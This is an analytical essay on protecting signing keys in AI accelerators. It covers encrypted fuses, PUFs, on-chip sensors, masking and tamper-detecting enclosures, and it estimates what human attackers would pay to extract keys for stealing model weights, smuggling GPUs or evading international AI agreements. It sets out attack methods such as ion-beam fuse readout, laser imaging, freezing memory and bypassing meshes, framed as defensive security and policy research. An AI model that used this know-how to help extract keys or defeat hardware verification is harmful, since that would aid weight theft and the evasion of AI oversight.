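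Apple designed this to protect users' requests, which are easier to protect than weights in one respect. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the original service, requires that nobody can target a particular user without attempting to compromise the whole system, even by tampering with machines in the supply chain. An attacker who breaks into one machine should see only the requests that happen to reach it. But every machine that runs a model has to load its weights, so an attacker who wants the weights may need to break into only one machine.

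A list also doesn't stop the operator from destroying a GPU that is on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key service and, for particularly risky models, keeping it offline except when a server has to load the weights. A forged request at any other time would then get no answer, and an extra request during a planned restart would stand out in the log. But the operator usually decides when servers restart, so a dishonest one could substitute a forged request for one from a server that was due to start. The log would show the number of requests the owner expected.

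## Making the key harder to read inside the chip

An operator who owns a GPU can open it, so the chip itself has to protect the key. Designers can scramble the fused bits, derive a key from the chip's physical irregularities, surround the key with shields and sensors, or split it across many wires. Several of these defences work only while the chip has power, so they do little against someone who reads the fuses of an unpowered chip.

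### Encrypting the fuses

Memory is easy to find on a chip because its cells form a regular grid, whereas ordinary logic looks like a jumble of millions of gates. Zonenberg and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting the data in the fuses and building the decryption circuit out of ordinary logic. An attacker who images the fuses gets only ciphertext and still has to find the decryption circuit and its key among the other gates.

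Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-centre chips, stores 512 encrypted bits in fuses. At power-on, the hardware decrypts them with a second secret, the obfuscation key, uses the result to derive the device's identity, and immediately clears the decrypted bits. Even Caliptra's fixed start-up code never has access to them. It gets only a handle, a reference to a slot in a protected key store.

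CHIPS Alliance (2025) allows two kinds of obfuscation key. One is a class key, which is the same number in every chip of a given design. CHIPS Alliance prefers the other kind, which comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives each chip's own secret from random manufacturing differences.

A class key costs the attacker a lot of work, but only once per chip design. Let c be the encrypted bits in the fuses, K the class key and D the decryption. The device secret is

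s = D(K, c).

Only c and s differ from chip to chip. An attacker who has taken apart a few chips to find K can decrypt the fuses of every other chip of that design almost instantly. Suppose finding K costs $2 million and reading one chip's fuses costs $5,000. The first device secret then costs about $2 million, but a thousand cost an average of $7,000 each. If somebody publishes K, later attackers pay only $5,000 per chip.

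Caliptra's source code is public, so an attacker knows in advance what the decryption circuit does and only has to locate the circuit and read K. CHIPS Alliance advises treating any secret that all chips share, such as K, as having low value, falling to zero within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can extract it by destroying one chip, whose loss would go unnoticed. In its threat table, CHIPS Alliance recommends the class key against dishonest factory staff and against tampering with the path from the fuses, but not against physical analysis of the fuses.

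AMD's *Spartan UltraScale+ Grey Key Generation* (2026) describes a commercial product with the same weakness. These chips can store a customer's key scrambled with a "family key". AMD tells customers not to call the result encrypted, to avoid confusion with a key protected by a PUF. Customers can also ask AMD for the family key, so an attacker might get it from a customer without opening a chip.

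Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, but CHIPS Alliance still wants the fuses protected so that reading them ruins the chip. It worries that someone in the supply chain could copy the secret and then pass the working chip on to an unsuspecting buyer. If the chip is ruined, the attacker has to get a counterfeit into the supply chain instead, which is much harder. This reasoning does not apply to an owner who wants to forge attestations, because the owner does not need to pass a working chip on to a buyer.

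It is also unclear how far Caliptra's protections apply to current AI chips. The 2025 specification lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. NVIDIA engineers contributed to the specification, but it does not name an NVIDIA GPU that contains Caliptra.

Encryption also gives attackers a new target, the decryption key. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Defense-in-Depth* that this key has to be on the chip too, where an attacker can try to recover it by measuring the chip's power consumption or emissions.

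### Keys that exist only when the power is on

A common kind of PUF uses static RAM (SRAM), the fast memory found in nearly every processor. When the power comes on, each SRAM cell settles to 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors usually make it settle to the same value each time. The resulting pattern varies randomly from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time a given chip powers on.

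A key must be identical at every start, but the cells' starting states vary slightly. If each cell had a 5% chance of starting in the wrong state, a 256-bit key read straight from 256 cells would be correct with probability 0.95²⁵⁶, or about twice in a million starts. The chip therefore needs stored helper data to correct the errors.

In a simple scheme, the chip uses 15 cells for each bit k of the key. When the manufacturer first sets up the key, the chip records the start-up value wᵢ of each cell and stores

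hᵢ = k ⊕ wᵢ,

where ⊕ (XOR) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. At a later start, the cells give slightly different values wᵢ′, and the chip computes hᵢ ⊕ wᵢ′. The answer is k for every cell that has started as before, so the chip takes the majority. At least eight of the 15 cells would have to be wrong to spoil one bit, and the whole key would fail about once in 21,000 starts. The helper data does not have to be secret. It shows which cells in a group agree with each other, but it does not give away k if the cells are equally likely to start as 0 or 1.

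Microchip's *SRAM Physically Unclonable Function (SRAM-PUF)* describes a commercial version in which the chip extracts a key only when needed and very briefly, so no key is present when the power is off. This is a serious obstacle to the ion-beam attack on the RP2350, which relied on permanent breaks in an unpowered chip. The transistor differences remain without power, so someone with fine enough needles could perhaps measure them, but in the example above they would have to measure 3,840 cells without disturbing them. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, notes that probing most PUFs is expected to destroy the secret.

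An attacker can also switch the chip on, after which the start-up pattern is ordinary data in ordinary memory cells. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues characterised the SRAM PUF of a test device and used a focused ion beam to produce a physical clone that gave the same response as the original. An attacker who has read the start-up pattern and the helper data can compute the key on any computer and forge attestations without making a physical clone.

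Laser imaging is one way to read the pattern. Krachenfels and colleagues needed 13 minutes per scan to image all 8,192 bits of their microcontroller's SRAM, 512 of which held the key. They tested their neural networks only on new images of the same chip, though they expected differences between chips to matter less than noise between measurements.

The microcontroller's memory cells were more than 200 times as large as the smallest cells in TSMC's 5 nm generation. Nobody seems to have published a laser readout of an SRAM PUF on a 4 nm chip. An attacker would also have to freeze the chip before it overwrites the start-up pattern.

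Some PUFs, called strong PUFs, can respond to a vast number of different challenges. In theory, they could prove a chip's identity without any key, but Bellemare reports that attackers have used machine learning to predict their responses. An SRAM PUF gives only one or a few responses, which is too few to train a model on.

A PUF is most useful when combined with encrypted fuses. If Caliptra's obfuscation key comes from a PUF, finding one chip's key does not help with the next chip. Imaging the fuses of a dead chip gives only ciphertext, so the attacker has to capture either the obfuscation key or the decrypted secret from each target while it is running. This rules out the destructive readout that would otherwise suit a thief of model weights, but not the fault and laser attacks that a smuggler would need anyway.

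### Shields and sensors

Other defences try to detect an attack so that the chip can erase its secrets or refuse to run. The table covers the main types and largely follows Rahman and colleagues.

| Defence | What it detects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Active shield | A cut in a mesh of signal wires above the circuit | An ion beam can reroute the wires or disable the alarm |
| Probe detector | The extra capacitance of a needle touching a wire | It is practical only for a few wires |
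| Charge sensor | Charge left on the chip by an ion beam | The attacker can neutralise the charge before the chip checks the sensor |
| Light sensor | Light reaching the silicon | It misses the long wavelengths used in thermal laser attacks |
| Temperature-sensitive oscillator | Heat from a laser | Small changes are hard to tell from normal variation |
| Voltage and clock monitors | Glitches in the power supply or clock | They can miss faults caused by a laser |

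In an active shield, the chip sends a changing pattern through the mesh and compares it at the far end with a copy sent through lower layers, so a cut wire causes a mismatch. The pattern has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew it could feed the expected signal in at the far end and then cut the mesh without being detected.

The attacker may also be able to drill between the mesh wires. If an ion beam can make holes R times as deep as they are wide, it can reach a target at depth d through an opening of width d/R. With R = 10 and a target 3 µm below the mesh, the opening is 0.3 µm wide. A mesh with gaps wider than that would not detect the hole.

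Rahman and colleagues say that nearly all such defences take up too much space or slow the chip too much for most high-end processors. A shield normally occupies a whole layer of wiring. This objection is weaker if the shield covers only the root of trust. Caliptra, for example, takes up about 0.25 mm². On a chip the size of an H100 (814 mm²), a shield over that area would use about 0.03% of one layer.

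Charge sensors are easier to defeat than they may sound. Zonenberg and colleagues routinely cancelled the charge on their samples by scanning them with an electron beam to get brighter images.

A chip can also clear its secrets when its settings change. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the hardware erases all device secrets and loads dummy values when it switches to debug mode. This should help against attacks like Cullen's on the RP2350, in which a fault turned on the debugging port.

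All the sensors in the table need power, so none of them would hinder an ion-beam readout of an unpowered chip. Cutting only part of the power can also disable sensors. When Krachenfels and colleagues read the key memory of a 20 nm FPGA, they powered only the battery-backed memory that held the key and turned off the main supply, which would also have turned off any sensor on that supply.

The alarm also works only when the chip has power. A chip cannot reset its fuses, but it can destroy a fused secret by burning every remaining 0 into a 1, and CHIPS Alliance requires this function in Caliptra chips that are to be certified under FIPS 140-3. Burning fuses takes power, so this defense fails against an attacker who never switches the chip on. Rahman and colleagues list memory that detects tampering and erases itself with or without power as a goal for future research. For now, responding to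 tampering on an unplugged machine requires a battery or a cover whose physical structure supplies the key.

Most shields also protect only the front. In 2019 Rahman and colleagues knew of no effective defence against needles that reach the circuit through the back of the chip. They did describe proposed defences against lasers, including tiny pyramids that scatter the reflected light, an opaque coating that the chip monitors for damage, and a metal layer attached so firmly that removing it would damage the silicon. The metal layer would work without power, but Zonenberg and colleagues attacked from the front and would not have needed to remove it.

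### Splitting a secret across many wires

Masking assumes that the attacker will get a needle onto some of the wires, and makes those wires useless on their own. The chip represents each secret bit x by m + 1 bits on separate wires, such that

x = r₁ ⊕ r₂ ⊕ … ⊕ rₘ₊₁.

To mask a key bit x, the chip picks m bits at random and chooses one more so that all m + 1 bits together encode x. Anyone who records only m of the wires sees random bits that reveal nothing about x. The chip picks new random bits in every clock cycle, so an attacker cannot restart it, move the needle and combine the recordings, which would work on an unmasked key.

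Rahman and colleagues say probe stations usually have four to eight needles. Splitting each bit across nine wires would therefore defeat most of them. But multiplying two masked bits would then take 81 multiplications instead of one, because the chip has to combine each of the nine parts of one bit with each of the nine parts of the other. This is practical for a small circuit that handles keys, but hardly for a whole processor. Masking also makes power analysis harder, because the signal on any one wire no longer depends on the key.

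The guarantee holds only if the attacker is limited to a few wires. A laser scan of a frozen chip can capture the state of every transistor in an area, including all nine parts of each bit. Knechtel (2021), in *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology*, makes the general point that formally secure schemes lose their guarantees once the assumed limits on attackers become obsolete. Masking also begins only after the chip reads the key from its fuses, so it doesn't protect a key stored whole in the fuses from someone who images them.

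### Making each key worth less

Zonenberg and colleagues consider it even more effective to avoid storing valuable, long-lived secrets on the chip. A chip that does need a secret should at least have one that no other chip shares. Identity keys are already unique to each chip, but firmware keys often are not.

If the chip only has to check that firmware is genuine, the maker can use signatures, which require the chip to hold only a public key or its hash. An attacker gains nothing by reading either. A product that checks firmware with a shared symmetric key is much more vulnerable, because anyone who reads the key from one unit can produce firmware that all the others accept.

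If the firmware also has to stay secret, the maker can encrypt it under a fresh key and then encrypt that key separately with each chip's public key. At 100 bytes per chip, this would add 10 megabytes for 100,000 GPUs. A thief who extracts one chip's private key can still decrypt the current firmware. But once the maker identifies that chip, it can leave it out of the next release, which is impossible when all the chips share one key.

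Keys derived from the firmware's hash, like Caliptra's, limit the damage in another way. In the scheme that Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes, the first code to run combines the device secret s with a hash of the next program and then blocks further access to s. In simplified form, the next program receives only

c₁ = HMAC(s, H(program)),

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key. If a flaw in the program leaks c₁, a corrected version receives a different secret, which nobody can compute from c₁.

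Caliptra also discards its identity keys after start-up, so an attacker who takes over the firmware later cannot find them. As a result, the first piece of updatable firmware cannot change without a restart. None of this helps if the attacker extracts the fused secret itself, as researchers did with the seed in AMD's server processors.

Short certificate lifetimes could limit how long a copied key stays useful. Caliptra's identity certificate practically never expires, though a maker could issue certificates that last a week. But if a GPU renews its certificate over the network by signing a request, a thief with a copy of its key can do the same. Renewal therefore has to depend on something the thief lacks, such as the GPU itself.

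An inspector could, for example, watch the owner burn new random bits into Caliptra's spare fuses and then register the new key. Verifiers that accept only the registered key would reject copies of the old key, and a GPU that the owner had destroyed could not be given a new key. Caliptra has 32 bytes of these fuses, in four slots, so this could be done at most four times per chip. The owner could also extract the new secret as soon as the inspector left.

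For model weights, even a one-day certificate would last too long, because one forged attestation is enough.

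## Enclosures that detect tampering and erase keys

The hardware security modules in banks are wrapped in a mesh of fine conductors. A battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh even when the rest of the module is off, and erases the keys if someone breaks a conductor. An enclosure like this could make up for the main weakness of a chip's own sensors, which is that they stop working when the power is off. But a GPU gives off far more heat than a bank's module and needs many more cables. Its identity key is also stored in fuses, which the circuit can't reset.

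### How a mesh protects a key

The earliest modules had switches under the lid that cut the power to the key memory. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the difficult opponent was the maintenance engineer, who could disable a sensor on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers began casting the core of the module in epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape it away and put a probe on the chips. In the mid-1980s IBM wound thin wire through the epoxy so that cutting into it would break the wire. An attacker could still sandblast the epoxy until the wire showed, then connect a bypass around a section before cutting it.

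The conductors in IBM's 4758, the leading module of the early 2000s, were four overlapping zigzag tracks in a plastic sheet. The surrounding material was chemically so similar to the tracks that an attacker would struggle to detect them. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, describe a later IBM module whose tracks are at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout varies randomly between units, so mapping one unit's mesh doesn't help an attacker with another.

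The monitoring circuit measures the electrical resistance of the mesh. A cut raises it sharply and a short circuit lowers it, but heat, vibration and interference also change the reading. The designer has to set the alarm threshold high enough to avoid false alarms but low enough to detect an attacker bypassing part of the mesh. When the alarm goes off, the circuit overwrites the key memory or cuts its power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the response time of active sensing at close to a millisecond, which leaves an attacker no time to reach a chip.

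Anderson and his students tried to attack the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. They found that a program on the host computer could make the module leak keys by sending it a series of permitted commands, an attack that a mesh does not prevent.

### Traces in erased memory

Erased memory can keep a trace of what it held, an effect called data remanence. If static RAM stores the same key for years, its cells become more likely to power up in the states they held. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module in which about 90% of the key bits reappeared at power-up, which was enough to recover the keys.

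The difficulty of correcting the wrong bits depends on the key's length. DES, which banks long relied on, has a 56-bit key. If 90% of the bits are right, about six are wrong, and there are only about 32 million ways to choose six bits out of 56. A 256-bit key would have about 26 wrong bits and more than 2¹¹⁰ ways to place them, although an attacker who powered up the memory many times might learn which bits were unreliable. Designers can reduce the effect by regularly inverting the stored bits, so that each cell spends half its time at 0 and half at 1.

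Cold also helps static RAM keep its contents without power. Below about −20 °C, it can keep them for several seconds, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen for minutes. An attacker could freeze the module, disconnect the power, cut through the mesh and move the memory chips to another circuit. The better modules therefore have a temperature alarm that erases the key before the memory gets that cold. How long a chip keeps its data also varies unpredictably, so a model that passes a test one year may fail it when the manufacturer buys more of the same chips a year later.

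The temperature alarm makes the modules awkward to ship, because an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C. Anderson's group bought some on eBay that did not work when they arrived. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

### Covers that supply the key

A cover can work without a battery if the key comes from the cover itself, because tearing it off while the power is off damages the only source of the key. Immler and colleagues built such a cover from an ordinary flexible circuit board. It contains two sets of crossing electrodes, and the capacitance between them (how much charge they store at a given voltage) varies slightly with the manufacturing. When the power comes on, a circuit under the cover checks for cuts and short circuits. It then measures 128 differences in capacitance, derives a key from them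 and decrypts the device's secrets. This makes the cover a PUF large enough to enclose a circuit board.

The team made 115 covers and drilled into several. A hole 0.3 mm wide always cuts at least one electrode in each set. One of these electrodes affects 16 of the 128 readings and the other affects eight, with one reading in common, so the hole spoils at least

16 + 8 − 1 = 23 readings.

Each reading contributes about 3.46 bits of uncertainty, so the attacker loses about 80 bits of the information behind the key. A single hole changed 47 readings in one test and all but one in another. A 0.2 mm hole cuts at least one electrode, but a 0.1 mm hole may miss them all. Another prototype uses a coating full of glitter, which a camera photographs from the inside. Drilling into the coating with a 0.1 mm bit changed the picture enough to produce a wrong key.

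Reliability is harder to achieve. Immler and colleagues found an average error rate of up to 0.1% per reading at room temperature. At that rate, about 12% of starts would have at least one wrong reading among the 128 taken (1 − 0.999¹²⁸). The device therefore needs error correction, which could also correct the readings changed by drilling and let an attacker recover the key.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem using measurements from the same covers. Heating a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C moved most readings by no more than 700 units and the worst by 1,500, on a scale divided into steps of 500. Drilling widened the spread of the readings nearly four times as much as heat did. The team designed a code that corrects the errors caused by noise and heat but leaves about 100 bits of a 306-bit secret unknown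 to an attacker who has drilled a hole. That would be far too many to guess, but the team tested the code only in simulation.

The design detects holes 0.25 to 0.3 mm wide, but lasers can make much smaller ones. Garb and colleagues argue that these smaller holes are of little use to an attacker because the finest commercial probing needles have shafts too thick to fit through them and tips only 3.3 to 5 mm long, so a thick casing would keep the tips from reaching the circuit. This is a sensible argument about commercial needles, but an attacker with a laboratory could make one with a longer tip.

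Maringer and Hiller (2025), who analysed the same kind of foil, also rely on the barrier to stop fault injection and electromagnetic measurements. They consider power analysis infeasible because an attacker outside the barrier can measure only the power consumption of the whole circuit board. This assumption suits a GPU, since the small processor that handles the keys uses a tiny part of the board's power.

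### Fused keys inside an enclosure

If an attacker broke into the best available enclosure around an H100, the alarm could wipe every key in RAM, but the attacker could still take the GPU apart and read the fuses.

For existing GPUs, the simplest remedy is to give the enclosure its own signing key in erasable memory. The verifier would accept an attestation only if both the GPU and the enclosure had signed it, so a copied fused key would no longer be enough. This works only if every verifier that matters requires both signatures, because an attacker with a copied key could still deceive a key service that accepted NVIDIA's attestation alone.

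A new GPU could store its fused secret encrypted under a key from the enclosure. If the enclosure were a PUF cover, breaking in would destroy that key, leaving only ciphertext in the fuses. The alarm could also burn the remaining fuses or destroy the chip if the enclosure stored enough energy to do so without mains power.

### Heat, cables and repairs

A B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, all that heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer is

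ΔT = Pt / (kA),

where P is the power, t the thickness, k the material's thermal conductivity and A the area. Garb and colleagues describe a PUF foil about 0.3 mm thick, made mostly of copper and polyimide, a plastic with a conductivity of around 0.2 watts per metre per degree. For an H100, with 700 watts passing through 814 mm², a plastic layer of that thickness would need a temperature difference of about 1,300 °C. Even a layer thirty times thinner would add 43 °C. The foil could surround a GPU and its cooler, but it could not go between them.

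Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider enclosures that contain the cooler. Air cooling needs openings, which they suggest filling with metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside. Radio sensing could then detect changes in the foam. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes this kind of sensing, in which an intruding object alters how radio waves travel through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests so far used only metal probes. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer heat to a second loop outside.

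Data must also pass through the enclosure wall. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. If the enclosure holds only one GPU, something inside must encrypt all of this traffic without slowing it down, or an attacker can read it by tapping the cables. A larger enclosure keeps more of the cables inside but makes repairs harder. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure in a sealed rack of 72 would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or about 97%. The owner could include spare GPUs and leave the failed ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, where the GPUs connect through a hub, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

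*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also points out that false alarms become more serious with scale. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in 100 years, a cluster with 100,000 enclosures would have about 1,000 a year. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 GPU, this would cost $30 million a year. Erasing the key instead is cheaper, but somebody the verifier trusts then has to inspect the GPU and install a new key.

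An owner with thousands of GPUs can also practise on some of them. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each failure destroys the GPU, a thief who wants model weights would ruin nine GPUs, worth $270,000, to get the one key needed. A smuggler who used the same method on 1,000 GPUs would have only about 100 left.

### Proposals for AI hardware

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip's work and signs statements about it. States could use these statements to check compliance with an AI agreement without seeing each other's models. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it wipes the signing key and can also permanently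 disable the chip. The alarm circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a country might worry that a rival could shut down its data centres.

Erasing the signing key is enough to prevent false signed statements, but disabling the chip is harder. With a PUF cover, the designer could encrypt the GPU's firmware so that the GPU can't start once the cover is broken. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the unencrypted firmware once could use it on every GPU, and one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They also consider disabling the chip with capacitors that send a destructive voltage through it, which could be added to existing designs, or with thousands or millions of antifuses spread through a new design.

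*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, from an August 2024 workshop, proposes having several defences monitor each other so that an attacker cannot study and defeat them one at a time. It warns that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smartcards and other low-power devices.

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can resist "even highly-motivated nation states". In the companion engineering report, Petrie and Aarne judge that such attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the two cannot estimate what this would cost per device. The project therefore needs enclosures that are better than any known to have been built and that can also cool a GPU.

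Commercial products offer limited evidence. In TamperSec's job advertisement, Jonathan H claims that the company's enclosures stop attackers from extracting data, stealing weights or disabling controls on the chip, but nobody seems to have published an independent test. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* promotes another company's ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server with the highest US certification for tamper protection. If a whole server can pass that evaluation, size alone doesn't prevent certification, but this doesn't show that the enclosure could cool eight GPUs.

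A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas described experiments in using commercially available products to destroy a GPU when a tamper sensor goes off. The speakers suggested that manufacturers could package valuable chips with such a system from the start. The work focused on destroying the GPU, which is probably easier than detecting tampering. It is also more important that the sensor is never wrong if setting it off reliably destroys the GPU.

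### Seals, cameras and guarded cables

If inspectors can visit, an enclosure may only need to show that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material. They estimate that this would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, with something ready to deploy within one to three years. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated without detection, but doing this to a large share of a data centre's GPUs would be much harder than doing it to one. Evidence of tampering helps against smuggling but not against the theft of model weights, which could be over before the next inspection.

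*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that combines cheap enclosures with sensors, radio jamming, guards and surprise inspections. It estimates, based on three weeks' research, that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. To keep the cost down, the design allows hidden channels that carry a few thousand bits a second. It could therefore keep a model's weights inside a building but not a key, because at 5,000 bits a second a terabyte of weights would take about 50 years to leak and a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second.

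*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes, instead of enclosing the GPUs, a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world that records a hash of everything that passes. An inspector can later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check that the declared work would have produced it. The scheme needs neither a processor that both sides trust nor the GPUs' fused keys. It still needs guards or cameras to make sure that no other cable leaves the building. Because it is designed to catch the results of undeclared work, it would not stop an owner from opening a GPU to steal a key.

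### Putting the checks on the GPU die

Some people would rather put the checking logic on the same die as the GPU. An attacker could try to disconnect a separate guarantee processor or feed it false signals. A circuit on the die has no cable to unplug, and Petrie and Aarne agree that signals inside a chip are much harder to alter. They add that nobody could divert GPUs from the supply chain before the checking logic was installed, because the factory would make both at once.

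One disadvantage of building checks into GPUs is the delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new GPUs would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Outsiders would also find it hard to audit checking circuits spread through a proprietary chip, though the manufacturer could put those circuits in a separate block and publish the block's design.

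Jonathan H replies that an attacker can also edit a die, using the focused ion beam described earlier. He has a commercial interest in enclosures, but Petrie, who proposes security circuits on the die, also lists enclosures among the defences against ion-beam editing. An enclosure makes it harder to get the chip under the beam, and circuits on the die make the editing itself more work.

Ansari expects most realistic attacks on built-in controls to target firmware and flaws in the checking logic, and describes physical attacks as "selective rather than industrial". If that is right, on-die checks might be enough to control how thousands of GPUs are used, but they would not be enough to stop a weight thief who needs only one GPU's fused key.

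## How much tamper resistance each use needs

No chip can keep its keys from an attacker with unlimited time and money, so a designer can only try to make a key cost more to copy than it is worth. A key that unlocks a leading AI model may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while a key that hides a smuggled GPU is worth only the profit on that GPU. A government that wants to evade an agreement on AI may hardly care how much copying a key costs.

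### A test of whether an attack pays

A simple sum makes it easier to compare these cases. An attack pays when

F + n(c + qP) < V.

F is the one-time cost of learning to attack a chip design, n is the number of keys the attacker needs, and c is the cost of extracting each one. P is the price of a chip, and V is the value of what the attacker gains. q is the number of chips destroyed per key obtained, so it can exceed 1 if most attempts fail. The formula is homemade and some of the numbers below are guesses, so only large differences between the results are meaningful.

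The price of reverse engineering is a starting point for estimating F. According to *Tamper Resistance*, Chinese laboratories charged about 30 cents per logic gate around 2020, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard chip with 100,000 gates. Once an attacker understands one card, copying another costs only as much as reading its memory.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, but an attacker needs to understand only the root of trust. If that took up 0.25 mm², like Caliptra, and were as densely packed as the rest of the chip, it would contain about 25 million transistors, or 6 million gates at four transistors each. At the smartcard rate of 30 cents a gate, understanding it would cost $1.8 million, and probably more at 4 nm, because smartcards have much larger features. If the attacker also ruins 100 GPUs at $30,000 each while practising and spends $5 million on staff and instruments, F is about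 $10 million.

In the table, the weight thief reads the fuses with an ion beam, which costs a few thousand dollars and destroys the GPU. The smuggler and the state need GPUs that still work afterward, so they use a hypothetical method that takes a working day on a rented ion beam and ruins one GPU for every ten keys.

| | Stealing one model's weights | Smuggling 10,000 GPUs | Evading an agreement with 100,000 GPUs |
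|---|---|---|---|
| Keys needed (n) | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of learning the attack (F) | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost per key (c) | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| GPUs destroyed per key (q) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total cost | $10 million | $70 million | $610 million |
| Value gained (V) | $300 million | $150 million | No useful price |

### One key for a model's weights

If the weights are worth $300 million, in line with IAPS's estimate, a thief who spends $10 million on a successful attack gains thirty times its cost. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected gain is $30 million, three times the cost.

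Almost all of the cost is F. Losing the GPU adds only $30,000, so a chip that always breaks when someone opens it is hardly safer than one that survives. To make the theft unprofitable, the designer would have to raise the cost of the first key above $300 million.

That cost can also fall sharply. If somebody published a complete method for attacking an AI accelerator, much as researchers have published the RP2350's memory map, the next thief would pay about $35,000. A laboratory that kept its method secret could use it against every company whose models run on the same GPU, so the total value it compares with F may be several times the value of one model.

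Making the fuses harder to read achieves little if the thief can use a cheaper attack. For now, a thief can use TEE.fail to deceive a key service with less than $1,000 of equipment, if the service accepts the processors that the attack works on.

The owner of the weights can also keep attackers away from the GPU. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links and mathematically verified protocols between their parts. RAND says companies could build them today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them impractical for most customers.

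### Ten thousand keys for smuggled GPUs

Suppose that a GPU sells in the prohibited country for $15,000 more than the smuggler paid. The markup on ten thousand GPUs is $150 million, and copying their keys costs $70 million. To remove the profit, the average cost per key, including ruined GPUs, would have to exceed $14,000. If a third of all attempts ruined the chip, the smuggler would lose a $30,000 GPU for every two keys copied, which would be enough to remove the profit even if the attack cost nothing else.

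A fault attack could be far cheaper than an ion beam. If it cost $100 per GPU and ruined one GPU for every hundred keys extracted, each key would cost $400, including $300 for ruined GPUs, and all 10,000 would cost $4 million. Location checks therefore need chips whose keys are each expensive to extract, or chips that often break during the attempt. A high fixed cost, F, is less useful because the smuggler can spread it over thousands of GPUs.

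It does keep out small smugglers. With the day-long method, each GPU leaves $9,000 towards the $10 million, so the attack is profitable only above about 1,100 GPUs. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller through a Malaysian shell company. The smuggler first put the chips in a data centre in Malaysia to deceive inspectors, and later sent them to China.

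On the numbers above, the smuggler could have copied all the keys and still made almost $12 million. But nobody was checking the chips' location, so the smuggler didn't need to copy any. CNAS notes that anyone can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may take years to expose one. Even an imperfect location check would make smuggling through shell companies much more expensive.

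The formula leaves out the risk of getting caught. If a smuggler had a 50% chance of losing all 10,000 GPUs, which cost $300 million, the expected loss would be $150 million, as much as the gain. So inspections can make up for some weakness in the chip.

### Agreements between states

Under an agreement to limit AI development, GPUs might have to sign records of their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes certificates that would confirm which code and data produced a model. A government that had copied its GPUs' signing keys could sign records of permitted work while the GPUs did something else.

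In the table, copying 100,000 keys costs $610 million. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) describes the most capable attackers as comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Doubling the cost per key would put the attack beyond that budget. But a government might spend more than $1 billion if it had already spent $3 billion on the GPUs and believed that its security depended on using them.

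An attacker who has agreed to monitoring may care much more about secrecy than an ordinary attacker does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assumes a "covert adversary" of this kind, who exploits any gap that carries little risk of discovery. Such an attacker loses if caught once, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender loses if one attack succeeds.

Inspectors have a large advantage when an attacker must extract many keys. Suppose each extraction independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving something an inspector would notice. The chance of copying 10,000 keys unnoticed would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Someone stealing model weights who needs only one key would escape notice 99.9% of the time.

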